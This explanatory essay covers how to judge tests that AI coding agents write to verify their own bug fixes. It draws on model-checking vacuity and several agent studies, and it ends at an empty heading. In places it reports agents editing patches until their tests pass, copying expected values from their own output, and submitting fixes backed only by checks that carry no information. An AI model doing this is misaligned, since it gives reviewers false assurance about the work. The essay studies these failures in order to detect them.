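Suppose, using invented figures, that 600 of every 1,000 patches from some agent are right, which gives a prior of 0.6. If a test passes on every patch, the probability that a passing patch is right stays at 0.6. If a better test passes on 95% of right patches and 40% of wrong ones, it passes on 570 right patches and 160 wrong ones, so the probability rises to 570/730, or about 0.78.

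The same test fails on 30 right patches and 240 wrong ones, so the probability that a patch that fails it is right is 30/270, or about 0.11. With these figures, a failure on the candidate patch is much stronger evidence than a pass. This will often be true, because a wrong patch can pass a single test in many ways, while a right patch should fail only if the test or the run is faulty.

The result is sensitive to the share of wrong patches that pass the test. In this table, the prior is still 0.6 and the test still passes on 95% of correct patches.

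| Share of wrong patches that pass | Probability that a passing patch is right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.93 |
| 0% | 1.00 |

Fail-first validation shows that T rejects one wrong program, the unchanged code, but it doesn't measure this share. T will also reject any patch that doesn't change anything T observes. T1 would accept such patches, so the check rules out some wrong patches that could otherwise pass. How many it rules out depends on the kinds of wrong patches the agent tends to write.

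A study by Guo and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many defective attempts a fail-first test must reject. It examined 154 attempts by agents running GPT-5.4, of which 101 were defective according to the official tests. Of those, 76 omitted something the issue required, 9 broke something that had worked, and 16 made no change to the code. A stable test that fails on the buggy version must reject the 16, because they left that version unchanged. It need not reject any of the other 85, so as many as 84% of the defective attempts could still pass. With that share in the invented example, a pass raises the probability that the code is correct from 0.60 to only 0.63. A decent test will do much better than this minimum, but how much better depends on what it asserts, and its failure on the buggy version doesn't show how good the assertion is.

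The 95% hasn't been measured either. If the test requires something that only the candidate patch does, most correct patches will fail it. Before a gate can use either figure, someone has to run the test on patches already known to be correct or incorrect.

The prior probability that a patch is right also matters, and it varies a lot between agents and tasks. Guo and colleagues found only 53 of the 154 attempts they examined acceptable, or 34%. Xu and Wu's agents, working without feedback on a different set of tasks, resolved about 66%. If both groups were given the invented test, which passes on 95% of right patches and 40% of wrong ones, a passing patch would have a 0.55 probability of being right in the first group and 0.82 in the second. A pass would therefore be enough to merge a patch in one project, while in another the patch would still need a careful reading.

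Although invented, the answer of 0.78 is realistic. In a study that Wu and colleagues review, 78% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed generated tests also passed the withheld evaluation. For GPT-4o, the figure was 67%.

More passes help only if they add information. If a second test has the same two pass rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, passing both raises the probability from 0.78 to about 0.89. But an exact copy of T3 passes whenever T3 does, so ten copies leave the probability at 0.78. A test that median([10, 20, 30, 40]) equals 25 is somewhat more useful because it would catch a function that returns 2.5 for every list, but it adds nothing against a patch that averages the middle values correctly and fails on an empty list. Agents can easily produce a dozen tests of this kind, and the number of passes then makes the evidence look much stronger than it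 is.

The calculation also assumes that the agent did not shape the patch to fit the test. If the agent keeps editing until the test passes, nearly all the patches it submits will pass, whether right or wrong, so a pass is little evidence that a patch is correct.

### Vacuous passes in model checking

Engineers who verify hardware designs have studied the same problem for decades. They use model checking, in which a program explores every state a model of the system can reach and checks whether a stated property always holds. This is far stronger than running a test because it covers every possible run of the model, but the property can still hold for an uninteresting reason.

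The standard example is a circuit that receives requests and grants them. The engineer wants to verify that every request is eventually granted, and writes this in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time:

AG(request → AF grant)

AG means "at every point in every run", and AF means "sooner or later, however the run continues". The arrow means "if … then", and logicians count an if-then statement as true whenever the "if" part is false. If a mistake in the model prevents any request from ever arriving, the property holds at every point, and the model checker reports success for a circuit that may never grant anything. Engineers say the property holds vacuously.

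A failed property is easier to investigate than one that holds, because the model checker usually supplies a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, by Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi, observes that most model checkers offer no comparable evidence when a property holds. Test runners have the same imbalance. When T3 fails, it prints the 3 it received, but when it passes, it normally prints nothing about what it checked.

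In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa published a method for detecting vacuous passes. They had found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment. The 20% figure summarises one laboratory's experience and shouldn't be read as a general rate, but it came from specialists using careful formal methods.

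The detection method alters the property and runs the model checker again. For the request example, it works like this:

1. The model checker confirms that AG(request → AF grant) holds.
2. The method replaces the part under suspicion, "AF grant", with "false", the value that makes the property hardest to satisfy.
3. The altered property, AG(request → false), can hold only if no request ever occurs. The model checker tests whether it does.
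4. If the altered property holds, the original was vacuous, because it would have held whatever happened to the grants.
5. If the altered property fails, the counterexample is a run that contains a request. Since the original property holds, the circuit grants that request, and the engineer has a run that shows the property at work.

The run in step 5 is called an interesting witness, and it provides evidence that a bare "yes" does not. For the limited class of properties that Beer and colleagues considered, the additional check is no more complex than the original one. Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to a much richer logic and checked whether each part of a property affects the result. This is harder when the same part appears in several places. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* explains that there may then be no single most demanding replacement for that part, and that if one exists,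 it need not be "true" or "false".

Later work recognized that not every vacuous pass is a problem. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard all the vacuities found in real designs as problems, and that some definitions of vacuity need slow algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for results of no interest. Ben-David and Kupferman start *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* from the observation that users find some results highly informative and others meaningless. A property about two clients competing for a circuit holds vacuously if this version of the design has only one client, and nothing needs repair. Regression-only tests such as T1 are similarly harmless unless somebody cites them as evidence of a fix.

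#### Changing the test or changing the program

*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* contrasts vacuity detection, which alters the property while keeping the system fixed, with coverage metrics, which do the reverse. If the altered system still satisfies the property, the property does not cover the altered part. Fail-first validation is closer to coverage because it runs the same test on a different version of the program. It tries only one alternative, the buggy version, whereas mutation testing tries many.

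Programmers can borrow the other approach as well. Suppose an agent writes a test that reads its examples from a file:

```python
def test_median_cases():
    for xs, expected in load_cases("median_cases.json"):
        assert median(xs) == expected
```

If the file contains an empty list of cases, the loop never runs and the test passes whatever median does, just as a check on how a circuit handles requests passes when no requests arrive. Fail-first validation catches this because the test also passes on the buggy version. Changing "expected" to "expected + 1" in the test and running it on the candidate also catches it, because a working test would then fail and this one still passes.

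Altering the assertion is useful when there is no buggy version to run, for example because the old code's environment no longer builds. But it is a weaker check for bug fixes. If the programmer changes T1 to require the result to be text, the altered test fails on the candidate, so T1 passes the vacuity check. Yet the original T1 passes on both the buggy median and the correct one, and only running it on the buggy version would reveal that.

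Altering the assertions catches one fault that fail-first validation misses. Suppose the agent puts T3's assertion at the top of test_median_cases, above the loop over the empty file. The combined test fails on the buggy version and passes on the fix, so the gate accepts it. The loop still checks nothing, but a reviewer may believe that the test covers every case the file was meant to contain. Changing each assertion in turn exposes the one in the loop, because the test still passes when its "expected" becomes "expected + 1".

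## What the tests that agents write for themselves show

In an experiment on 110 repair tasks, Xu and Wu found that 46.0% of agents' passing checks carried no information about the bug. The agent ran on gpt-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, and could read files, edit them and run commands in any order until it submitted a patch. Half the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the subset of SWE-bench that professional developers had screened. The other half came from SWE-rebench, a collection of issues that users filed after the model's training data ended, so the model is less likely to have been trained on their fixes. Xu and Wu planned 660 runs and lost 17 to infrastructure failures.

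In the remaining 643 runs, the agent carried out 3,730 checks after its first edit to production code. Xu and Wu excluded the checks that did not pass and those they could not compare across versions, which left 2,548. Of these, 1,171 (46.0%) also passed on the buggy version, and the other 1,377 failed on it.

That figure overstates the problem, because it includes cases where the agent ran the project's existing tests, and an agent that runs one of those alongside one good test of the bug has done nothing wrong. But the figure also pools all 643 runs, including some in which Xu and Wu prompted the agent to think about its evidence, so the share for agents without that prompting is probably a little higher.

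The results over a whole run matter more. When the agent received no extra messages, 72.9% of runs contained at least one passing check that failed on the buggy version. In another 23.8%, the agent submitted a patch even though every comparable check that passed would also have passed on the buggy version, which Xu and Wu call evidence-inadequate closure.

The 23.8% could be off in either direction. The problem may be larger, because a run counts as adequate if even one check fails on the buggy version, including a check like T4 that checks for the wrong answer. It may also be smaller, because Xu and Wu left out checks that depend on a name from the agent's own patch, and some of those may have tested the fix properly. They also left out everything the agent ran before its first edit, but this probably matters little, because a test that the agent ran only before the fix has never passed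 on the candidate patch.

### Telling the agent what its test does on the buggy version

An agent that sees a test pass gets no hint of whether the test would have passed anyway. Xu and Wu tried supplying that information. They ran each task under three conditions, twice per condition:

- In the first, the agent worked without interruption.
- In the second, each new passing check triggered a general reminder that a passing check may cover only part of the issue. It asked the agent to consider whether the check was "sensitive to the reported behavior".
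- In the third, Xu and Wu's live system told the agent how each new passing check fared on the buggy version. If the check passed there too, the message explained that it did not distinguish the two versions.

Xu and Wu included the reminder because any message might make an agent more careful. They matched its length and tone to the message with the real result, so a difference between the second and third conditions should come from the result itself.

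| | No message | Reminder | Result on the buggy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in inadequate closure | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Runs with at least one discriminating check | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Runs that solved the issue | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

The real result lowered inadequate closure by 7.8 percentage points compared with the reminder. If the result made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about three times in a thousand (p = 0.0029). The effect kept its direction whichever repository Xu and Wu left out. Inadequate closure became less frequent on 19 of the 109 comparable tasks, became more frequent on 5, and didn't change on the other 85.

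It is less clear whether 7.8 points is enough to matter. Before the experiment, Xu and Wu set 10 points as the smallest effect of interest, reasoning that a change of that size would alter which of an agent's patches somebody would accept. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 12.9 points, so the true effect could be well below that threshold or somewhat above it. The reminder's own effect is even less certain. It lowered inadequate closure by 3.2 points in within-task comparisons, but the interval includes zero.

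Better evidence didn't lead to detectably more repairs. The share of solved issues was 0.5 points higher with the real result than with the reminder, with an interval from 3.7 points lower to 4.7 points higher. A large gain was unlikely, because the messages moved only about 8 runs in every 100 out of inadequate closure. About a third of all runs fail, and if those 8 failed at the same rate, fewer than 3 of them had a wrong patch. Repairing all of these would have raised the share of solved issues by less than 3 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The rest of the 8 would already have had a correct patch, and the better test would only have given the agent more reason to trust it.

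Runs with good evidence were more likely to succeed. Xu and Wu built a statistical model to predict which runs would solve their issue, first from background variables alone and then with measures of the evidence added. The first model ranked a solved run above an unsolved one 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the evidence measures raised this to 69%. But a bug that is easy to reproduce may also be easy to fix, so the association doesn't show that writing a discriminating test helps the agent find the fix.

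The messages were only advice, and although almost every run in the third condition received them, 13.6% of those runs still ended in inadequate closure. A gate that requires a test to fail on the buggy version would have rejected those patches. It would also have rejected some correct ones, and Xu and Wu's experiment can't show how the agent would have responded to a rejection.

#### Two small replications

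Xu and Wu repeated the experiment twice on a subset of 20 tasks. In the first replication, they required the agent to submit a plan before acting and to go through a verification phase before submitting its patch. Without any messages, inadequate closure was 8.3%, compared with 18.9% on the same tasks when the agent worked freely. So few bad cases remained that the messages had little to improve.

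The second used a different OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra. Without messages, 40.5% of its runs ended in inadequate closure. The reminder alone cut this by 7.5 points, and the real result produced no detectable further reduction. The estimated rate was 2.5 points higher with the real result than with the reminder alone, but the interval runs from 16 points lower to 21 points higher. Twenty tasks are therefore too few to tell whether terra ignores the information or uses it much as sol does.

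A team that runs agents could reasonably try a required verification step and a well-timed reminder first, since both are easy to add. It could also conclude that a test's result on the buggy version is more useful to whoever decides whether to accept the patch than it has so far been to the agent.

### Tests as a way of looking around

So many checks are uninformative partly because agents often run code to find something out rather than to prove a fix. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 recorded runs in which six models from late 2025 attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agent software was deliberately simple. Its instructions recommended testing edge cases but let the model decide whether, when and how to write tests.

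Chen and colleagues examined the test files of the five models that wrote enough of them to study. The files contained 8,796 assertions and 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program, or about five prints for every assertion. For the bug in the median function, such a file might contain `print(median([1, 2, 3, 4]))`. The agent runs it, reads 2.5 and moves on. This is a sensible way to explore unfamiliar code, but the file will pass whatever number it prints, so it exposes the bug only if the model notices that the output is wrong.

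Depending on the model, 52% to 60% of the assertions were of a useful kind, checking for an exact value as T3 does. Another 15% to 20% were basic checks like T1's, for example that a result exists or has a certain type. An assertion's form doesn't determine whether it fails on the buggy version, but basic checks are more likely to pass there than exact-value checks.

Chen and colleagues also looked at whether writing tests goes with solving issues, and found very little connection:

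| Model | Attempts with a new test file | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The two models that wrote tests most often were among the three that solved the fewest issues. Within a single model, successful and failed attempts differed much less in how often they included a test file. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the rates were 97.5% for successful attempts and 97.8% for failed ones. Agents also ran their new tests more often on issues they failed to solve, an average of 6.5 times compared with 4.8 on issues they solved, presumably because agents work longer on hard issues.

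Comparisons like these can't show what tests contribute, so Chen and colleagues changed the instructions for four of the models. GPT-5.2 had almost never written new test files, but it nearly always did when they asked it to. It still solved 359 of 500 issues, though 27 issues went from unsolved to solved and another 27 went the other way. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write test files, it used 49% fewer input tokens (the units of text a model reads) and solved 13 fewer issues. The change in the number of solved issues was not statistically significant for any of the four models.

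Chen and colleagues counted only new test files, so an agent that wrote none could still run the project's own tests or try a line of code directly. They also ran each condition only once per task, and for Kimi K2 Thinking the interval includes a drop of 6.4 percentage points, which would be a serious loss. The results therefore don't establish that agents can do without testing. They do show that the number of test files is a poor guide to whether an agent has fixed the bug. Xu and Wu's statistical model was a somewhat better guide because it used the checks' results on the buggy version.

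Some tests are uninformative simply because they replace parts of the program with stand-ins, called mocks. Xu and Wu cite a 2026 study by Hora and Robbes, which found that agents' commits use mocks more heavily than other commits do.

### Writing the test with the code in view

Agents also write poor tests because they have already seen the code, and several experiments have measured how much this matters.

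In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) first had five models write ten solutions to each of many small Python tasks. From the wrong solutions, they discarded any that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. For each task, they kept the remaining solution that failed the fewest tests. This left a set of plausible programs with faults that are fairly hard to notice.

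The models then wrote tests for these tasks under two conditions. In one, the model received only the task description, in a new conversation. In the other, the conversation already contained the faulty solution as the model's own earlier answer when the request for tests came. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on the benchmark's correct one.

Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty solution. All five models did worse in the second condition, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering.

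Konstantinou and colleagues then looked for the reason. With the code in view, the models wrote at least as many tests, which covered about the same share of its lines. Their inputs were no worse either, since tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behaviour least, yet detected the most faults. A test can trigger a fault but miss it by asserting the wrong result, such as a test of the buggy median that calls median([1, 2, 3, 4]) and expects 3. The models therefore probably took their expected values from the code in front of them, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not examine the assertions directly.

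When models could see the faulty code, adding the description helped them detect only 1.9 percentage points more faults. Asking them to summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question and correct their own tests didn't close the gap. Even a deliberately vague description on its own worked better than a full description shown with the faulty code.

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found much the same with eleven earlier models. On a set of short programming exercises, 80.4% of the tests were right when the models saw the description with correct code, and 57.1% when they saw it with incorrect code. On 41 real bugs from open-source projects, the tests caught 13.5% when the models had seen the repaired code and 7.1% when they had seen the buggy code. An agent fixing a bug doesn't yet have the repaired code, so the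 lower figure is closer to its situation.

Huang and colleagues found that models were less likely to be misled by code they had written themselves than by code from elsewhere, which complicates the usual view that authors can't see their own mistakes. The main problem may be seeing wrong code at all, whoever wrote it. If so, having a different model write the test won't help much when that model reads the same code first.

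Both experiments used models smaller or older than those behind today's best agents, and mostly short exercises. An agent in a real repository can run code and look up how other parts of the project behave, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over. But the results pointed in the same direction across sixteen model tests and both kinds of material, so it would be surprising if large projects differed.

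#### Two places to copy from

In a repair, the agent sees two versions of the code that may be wrong, and fail-first validation protects against only one of them.

The gate rejects a test that copies its expected value from the buggy version, because the test passes on that version. Tests that copied their expected values from the faulty solutions in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment could therefore get through the gate only if nobody ran them on those solutions.

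The gate does not catch an expected value copied from the patched code's output. If the agent has already changed median to return the lower middle value, it can run the function, see 2 and write T4, which passes the gate. An agent that edits the code before writing tests risks this error whenever its patch is wrong.

### When the fix and the test are wrong together

A passing test is useful evidence partly because the test and the fix are separate attempts to state what the program should do. If their mistakes were unrelated, a wrong fix would usually be paired with a correct test and fail it. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* measures how far this holds when one agent writes both.

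The agent, using GPT-5-mini, attempted 433 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and wrote a fix and a test in the same run. A fix counted as correct if it passed the developers' held-out tests, and a test counted as correct if it failed on the original code and passed with the reference fix.

| | Test right | Test wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix right | 233 | 34 | 267 |
| Fix wrong | 80 | 86 | 166 |
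| Total | 313 | 120 | 433 |

The fix was wrong in 38.3% of the runs and the test in 27.7%. If the two kinds of error were independent, both would be wrong in 38.3% × 27.7% = 10.6% of the runs, or about 46. In fact both were wrong in 86 runs, or 19.9%, which is 1.87 times as many. Put another way, when the agent wrote a wrong test, its fix was wrong 72% of the time, and when it wrote a right test, its fix was wrong 26% of the time. (The 80 wrong fixes with right tests have a different cause, which is that a fail-to-pass test can be lax.)

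According to *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, this suggests that the fix and the test misread what the program should do in the same way, as T4 and a patch that returns the lower middle value do.

Shared misreadings are surely part of it, but some issues are also harder than others, and that alone would make the fix and the test fail together more often than predicted. Suppose that half of all issues are easy and half are hard, and that two people independently write the fix and the test. Each is wrong on 10% of easy issues and 60% of hard ones, or 35% overall. Multiplying the overall rates predicts that both will be wrong about 12% of the time, but they will actually both be wrong 18.5% of the time, about 1.5 times as often, without any shared thinking. The prediction of 10.6% also uses overall error rates and doesn't account for difficulty. A fairer comparison would have separate agents write the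 fix and the test for the same 433 tasks, and count how often both go wrong.

The 19.9% also includes every run in which the test and the fix were both wrong, even if they were wrong in different ways. A gate risks accepting a wrong fix only when the wrong test passes on it. If the agent wrote T4 but its patch returned a different wrong number from the one T4 expects, the test would fail and somebody would check again.

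Even so, the link affects how strongly a pass suggests that a patch is correct. That depends mostly on the share of wrong patches that pass the test, and a misreading shared by the test and the patch raises this share. A test may accept nearly all of its own author's wrong patches even if it rejects most of those written by others. Consistent with this, Xu and Wu cite a finding by Lin and colleagues that when commercial agents fail an official evaluation, they have often passed their own checks.

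### Writing the test before the fix

If the agent writes the test first, it has no patch to copy an expected value from. It could still copy one from the behavior of the buggy code, but that test would pass before the fix, so checking that the test fails would catch it. The agent therefore has to get the value from the issue, the documentation or its own understanding of the problem.

Writing the test first also exposes some misreadings. Suppose the agent works out from the issue that the answer should be 2.5 and writes T3, but its patch mistakenly returns the lower middle value, 2. T3 fails, and the agent has to decide whether the test or the patch is wrong. If it had patched first, it might have copied the 2 from the patch's output into the test and never noticed a conflict.

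*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* describes CoHarden, a system that works in two phases. In the first, the agent may write a test but may not change any source file. It is instructed to focus on the most visible sign of the bug, such as a wrong output or an error message, rather than on how the code works inside. In the second phase, called hardening, the agent writes a fix and then revises the fix and the test together over several rounds, while the system runs the test on deliberately flawed versions of the fix. Leaving out one or both phases gives some idea of what each contributes.

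| Version of the system | Issues solved | Fail-to-pass tests, judged by the reference fix |
|---|---|---|
| Test first, then hardening | 69.4% | 78.9% |
| Hardening only | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Test first only | 61.0% | 82.6% |
| Neither | 61.4% | 72.7% |

Writing the test first improved the tests even without hardening, raising the share of fail-to-pass tests from 72.7% to 82.6%. On its own it did not improve the fixes, as the system solved 61.0% of the issues when it wrote the test first and 61.4% when it did not. With hardening, writing the test first raised the share of issues solved by 7 points.

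These figures support the argument for testing first but don't quite prove it. They don't include how often the fix and the test were wrong together, so they don't show directly that errors in one became less linked to errors in the other. The benefit may also fade once the agent starts revising the test alongside the fix, because it can then see a patch again. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* suggests this as one reason why the gains level off after the third round. Locking the test files before the fix, as Anthropic's course material recommends, would preserve the benefit.

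Writing the test first doesn't correct a misreading of the issue. An agent that misreads the median as the lower middle value will write T4, see it fail on the buggy version, and then write a patch that passes it. A second author who reads only the issue offers some protection, though less if the issue is ambiguous. The best source for the expected value is the person who reported the bug, as in the Day.js issue. In the median example, the user reported only that the answer was wrong, so the agent had to work out the right one.

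## Tests that fail for the wrong reason or demand the wrong behaviour

Almost any mistake in a test, such as a misspelt name, a missing import or a wrong expected answer, will make it fail on the buggy version. All five tests below fail on the buggy median function, but only T3 is worth keeping.

| Test | What pytest reports on the buggy version | After a correct fix by someone else |
|---|---|---|
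| calls `medain([1, 2, 3, 4])` | name 'medain' is not defined | still fails |
| calls `median(1, 2, 3, 4)`, without square brackets | median() takes 1 positional argument but 4 were given | still fails |
| T5: imports a function that only the agent's patch defines | cannot import name | still fails, unless the fix happens to use that name |
| T4: the result equals 2 | assert 3 == 2 | still fails |
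| T3: the result equals 2.5 | assert 3 == 2.5 | passes |

The first two tests usually do little harm, because they also fail on the candidate patch and the agent notices its mistake. They become a problem if the agent changes the code to make them pass. For example, it could let median accept four separate numbers. The second test would then fail before the patch and pass after it, as a good test would.

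T4 and T5 pass the check without such help. They are wrong-property tests, which fail on the buggy version but test for something other than the required behaviour, so they can also fail on a correct fix. T4 requires the wrong number, and T5 requires a particular function name, although a programmer can fix the bug without creating a new function.

### Failing for the reported reason

A test fails for the reported reason if the symptom that makes it fail is the one the issue describes. Whoever runs the gate can check this in three steps:

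1. Look at the kind of failure. If the issue describes a wrong result, the test should fail at an assertion, not at an import or a misspelt name.
2. Find the line. If the test has several assertions, the one that failed should be the one about the reported behaviour, not a check of the set-up.
3. Compare the observed value with the issue. Here the message should show median returning 3 for the list that the user complained about.

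A program can do the first two steps, because the test runner prints the type of error and the line number. The third needs a person or a model to read the issue.

If the first step turns up an import error, the result on the buggy version is unknown rather than bad. In this case, Xu and Wu's live system sent the agent a separate message that described its pass as "unverified evidence for the reported issue" and suggested a more direct check.

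Bugs that cause a crash need more care, since a correct test will crash too. In *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026) describe a test for a Django command that loads saved data into a database. The command reportedly crashed when a table's name was also a keyword in the database language SQL. The model's test crashed too, but only because it hadn't created the table. A gate that required only a crash could have accepted the test, and only the error message would have shown the mistake.

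A test can also fail at its assertion for a reason unrelated to the bug. Another test in the same collection, for the Python library xarray, had sound logic but listed two dimension names in the opposite order from the library, so it would fail even after a correct fix.

#### Starting from a test that passes

AssertFlip, a tool described by Filippelli and colleagues, builds tests that can hardly fail anywhere except at their assertion. It first has a model write a test that passes on the buggy version, and then inverts the assertion. For median, the first test would assert that the result for [1, 2, 3, 4] equals 3. It passes, which shows that the import and the call both work. Inverting the assertion gives "the result is not 3", which is T2, so when T2 fails, the cause must be the value that median returned.

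The method seems to work as intended. With GPT-5-mini, errors in the test environment invalidated 1.9% of AssertFlip's tests, compared with 7.3% of those written by OpenHands, a general-purpose agent. But AssertFlip produced tests for only 263 issues, compared with 464 for OpenHands, so its lower error rate may be partly because it produced no tests for some difficult issues.

Inverting the assertion does not give the model the right answer. To write a stricter test than T2, the model has to replace the 3 with a number of its own, and it may choose 2.

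T4 also gets through all three steps above. It fails at its assertion, on the expected line, and the message "assert 3 == 2" shows the 3 that the user complained about. Checking the reason for the failure verifies only the observed value, 3. The 2 is a claim about what median should return, and running the buggy version cannot confirm it.

### How often the expected value is wrong

Xu and Wu could check such claims because they had the developers' reference fixes. Of the 1,377 passing checks that failed on the buggy version, 370 (26.9%) also failed on the reference fix.

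Some of those 370 probably came from correct patches, with tests that required, for example, the exact wording of an error message. Xu and Wu warn that using these tests as acceptance criteria would mean rejecting correct alternative fixes.

The 26.9% excludes tests like T5, which are among the 370 checks (the matching number is a coincidence) that Xu and Wu set aside as not comparable. The share would be 42% if all 370 had failed on both the buggy version and the reference fix, and 21% if all had failed on the buggy version but passed on the reference fix.

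Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found a much higher rate in a harder setting. Rajan was looking for benchmark tasks whose tests accept wrong patches, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write extra tests for them, each meant to fail on one particular wrong patch and pass on the reference fix, which was the developers' own solution. Of the 111 tests written in one run, 40 passed on the reference fix, 65 failed on it, and 6 crashed or never ran. Excluding those 6, the failure rate on the reference fix was 61.9%.

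That isn't an estimate for tests that have failed first, because Rajan didn't screen these tests on the buggy version. The model was also trying to catch wrong patches that already passed the official tests, which is harder than reproducing the original bug. All the tests came from 11 tasks, with retries after each failure, and Sonnet 4 is now an old model. The result still shows how easily a plausible test can require behaviour that correct code doesn't have.

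Rajan diagnosed six of the bad tests from another run, and each had a definite error. One asserted that Django's `escape` function decodes HTML entities, the codes web pages use for characters such as "<", when it encodes them. Another expected an argument to default to None, but the argument has no default. Both resemble T4. A third passed the same argument twice, so Python stopped with an error before the test could check anything, much as it does for a misspelt name.

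#### Mechanical errors and misread requirements

Rajan cites Filippelli and colleagues for the claim that mechanical errors dominate among failing reproduction tests. Their study used SWT-Bench, a benchmark that asks for tests that fail on the original code and pass once the reference fix is applied. They collected 435 tests that did not do this, written by AssertFlip and OpenHands with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. Two researchers labelled every test, and a third settled disagreements.

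| What went wrong | Tests | Share | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical failure | 258 | 59% | the test environment breaks before the test starts; the test misuses a library |
| Faulty implementation | 158 | 36% | the assertion checks the wrong thing; the input never triggers the bug |
| Misread requirement | 19 | 4% | the test overlooks an edge case or a condition stated in the issue |

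Rajan's summary is therefore accurate, but the share of mechanical errors depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o-mini in OpenHands contributed 180 of the 435 tests, and 92% of all the tests it wrote were bad. Without that combination, mechanical errors account for 131 of the remaining 255 tests, or 51%.

Better models will probably make fewer mechanical errors, and the bad tests that remain will then be harder to spot. Filippelli and colleagues describe a Django issue for which GPT-4o-mini's test in OpenHands failed because a module was missing. GPT-5-mini's test was well formed but ignored the issue's requirement that the test use Django's migration library. A gate can detect a missing module automatically, but someone has to read the issue to notice that a test ignores one of its requirements.

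The 58 tests with an incorrect assertion come closest to T4. One test for a crash in the astronomy library Astropy accepted only an empty list, although a list of valid file formats could also be right.

For 11 of the bad tests, Filippelli and colleagues then added a sentence to the issue that named the likely mistake, for example by asking the model to check that its assertions reflected all the expected outcomes, and ran AssertFlip again. Seven of the 11 new tests met the requirement, including all three whose earlier versions had a wrong assertion. The model might have written better tests on a second attempt anyway, so a sample this small can't show how much the extra sentence helped.

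### Asking a model to judge the test

Another language model can judge whether a test is sound without needing a correct version of the code. Rajan measured how well this works. The judge was given each new test and the wrong patch it was meant to catch, and its verdict was usually decided by a vote of three samples. A verdict of "blocks" was a prediction that the test would pass on the reference fix and fail on the wrong patch.

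Across four runs, the judge gave this verdict 92 times. Rajan then ran the tests and settled 61 of the cases; in the rest, a test would not run or a patch would not apply. The judge was right in 31 of the 61, or 51%. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference fix, and in the other 16 it passed on both versions, so it blocked neither.

All 14 mistakes of the first kind came from the one run in which nobody had tried the tests on the reference fix beforehand. The judge was right in 5 of 19 cases in that run. In the three runs where the software first discarded tests that failed on the reference fix, the judge was right in 26 of 42 cases, or 62%, which is still poor. The remaining mistakes were all tests that couldn't tell the wrong patch from the reference fix, and one more test run would have exposed them.

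In the run without the extra check, the judge's verdicts implied that the new tests had repaired 7 of 8 faulty tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. The sample is small and comes from one family of models, and a stronger judge might do better. But running a test takes seconds and gives a definite answer, so a judge makes sense only for questions that can't be settled by running the test on an available version of the code.

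### Developers write these tests too

People make the same mistakes, and the evidence comes from benchmarks whose tests had all failed on the buggy version and passed on the reference fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged.

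They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. That total consists of 35.5% with what OpenAI calls "narrow" tests, which enforced implementation details; 18.8% with "wide" tests, which checked for functionality that the problem description never mentioned; and 5.1% with various other faults. OpenAI attributes the whole 59.4% to the tests in one place and to "test design and/or problem description" in another. Faults in the tests and in the description are hard to separate, since a test that requires a particular function name would be fair if the description gave the name.

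OpenAI's example of a narrow test is a real case of T5. A user asked for Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, to take account of type hints, which are programmers' notes on what type a value should have. The developers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name. Many valid solutions don't contain a function with that name, so they fail with an import error. SWE-bench's filter was meant to exclude tasks of this kind, but this one got through.

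The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The developers had fixed three issues in one pull request, and their tests covered all three. The benchmark gave models only the last issue, so they often fixed exactly what it described and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are bound to be common. If the other 362 problems had no flaws, the share for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. That is still a lot, given that three experts reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024.

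Some models passed these tests anyway, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later Django release. A wrong-property test can therefore reject a correct patch and accept one from a model that recalls the developers' fix.

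#### The audit and repair of SWE-bench Pro

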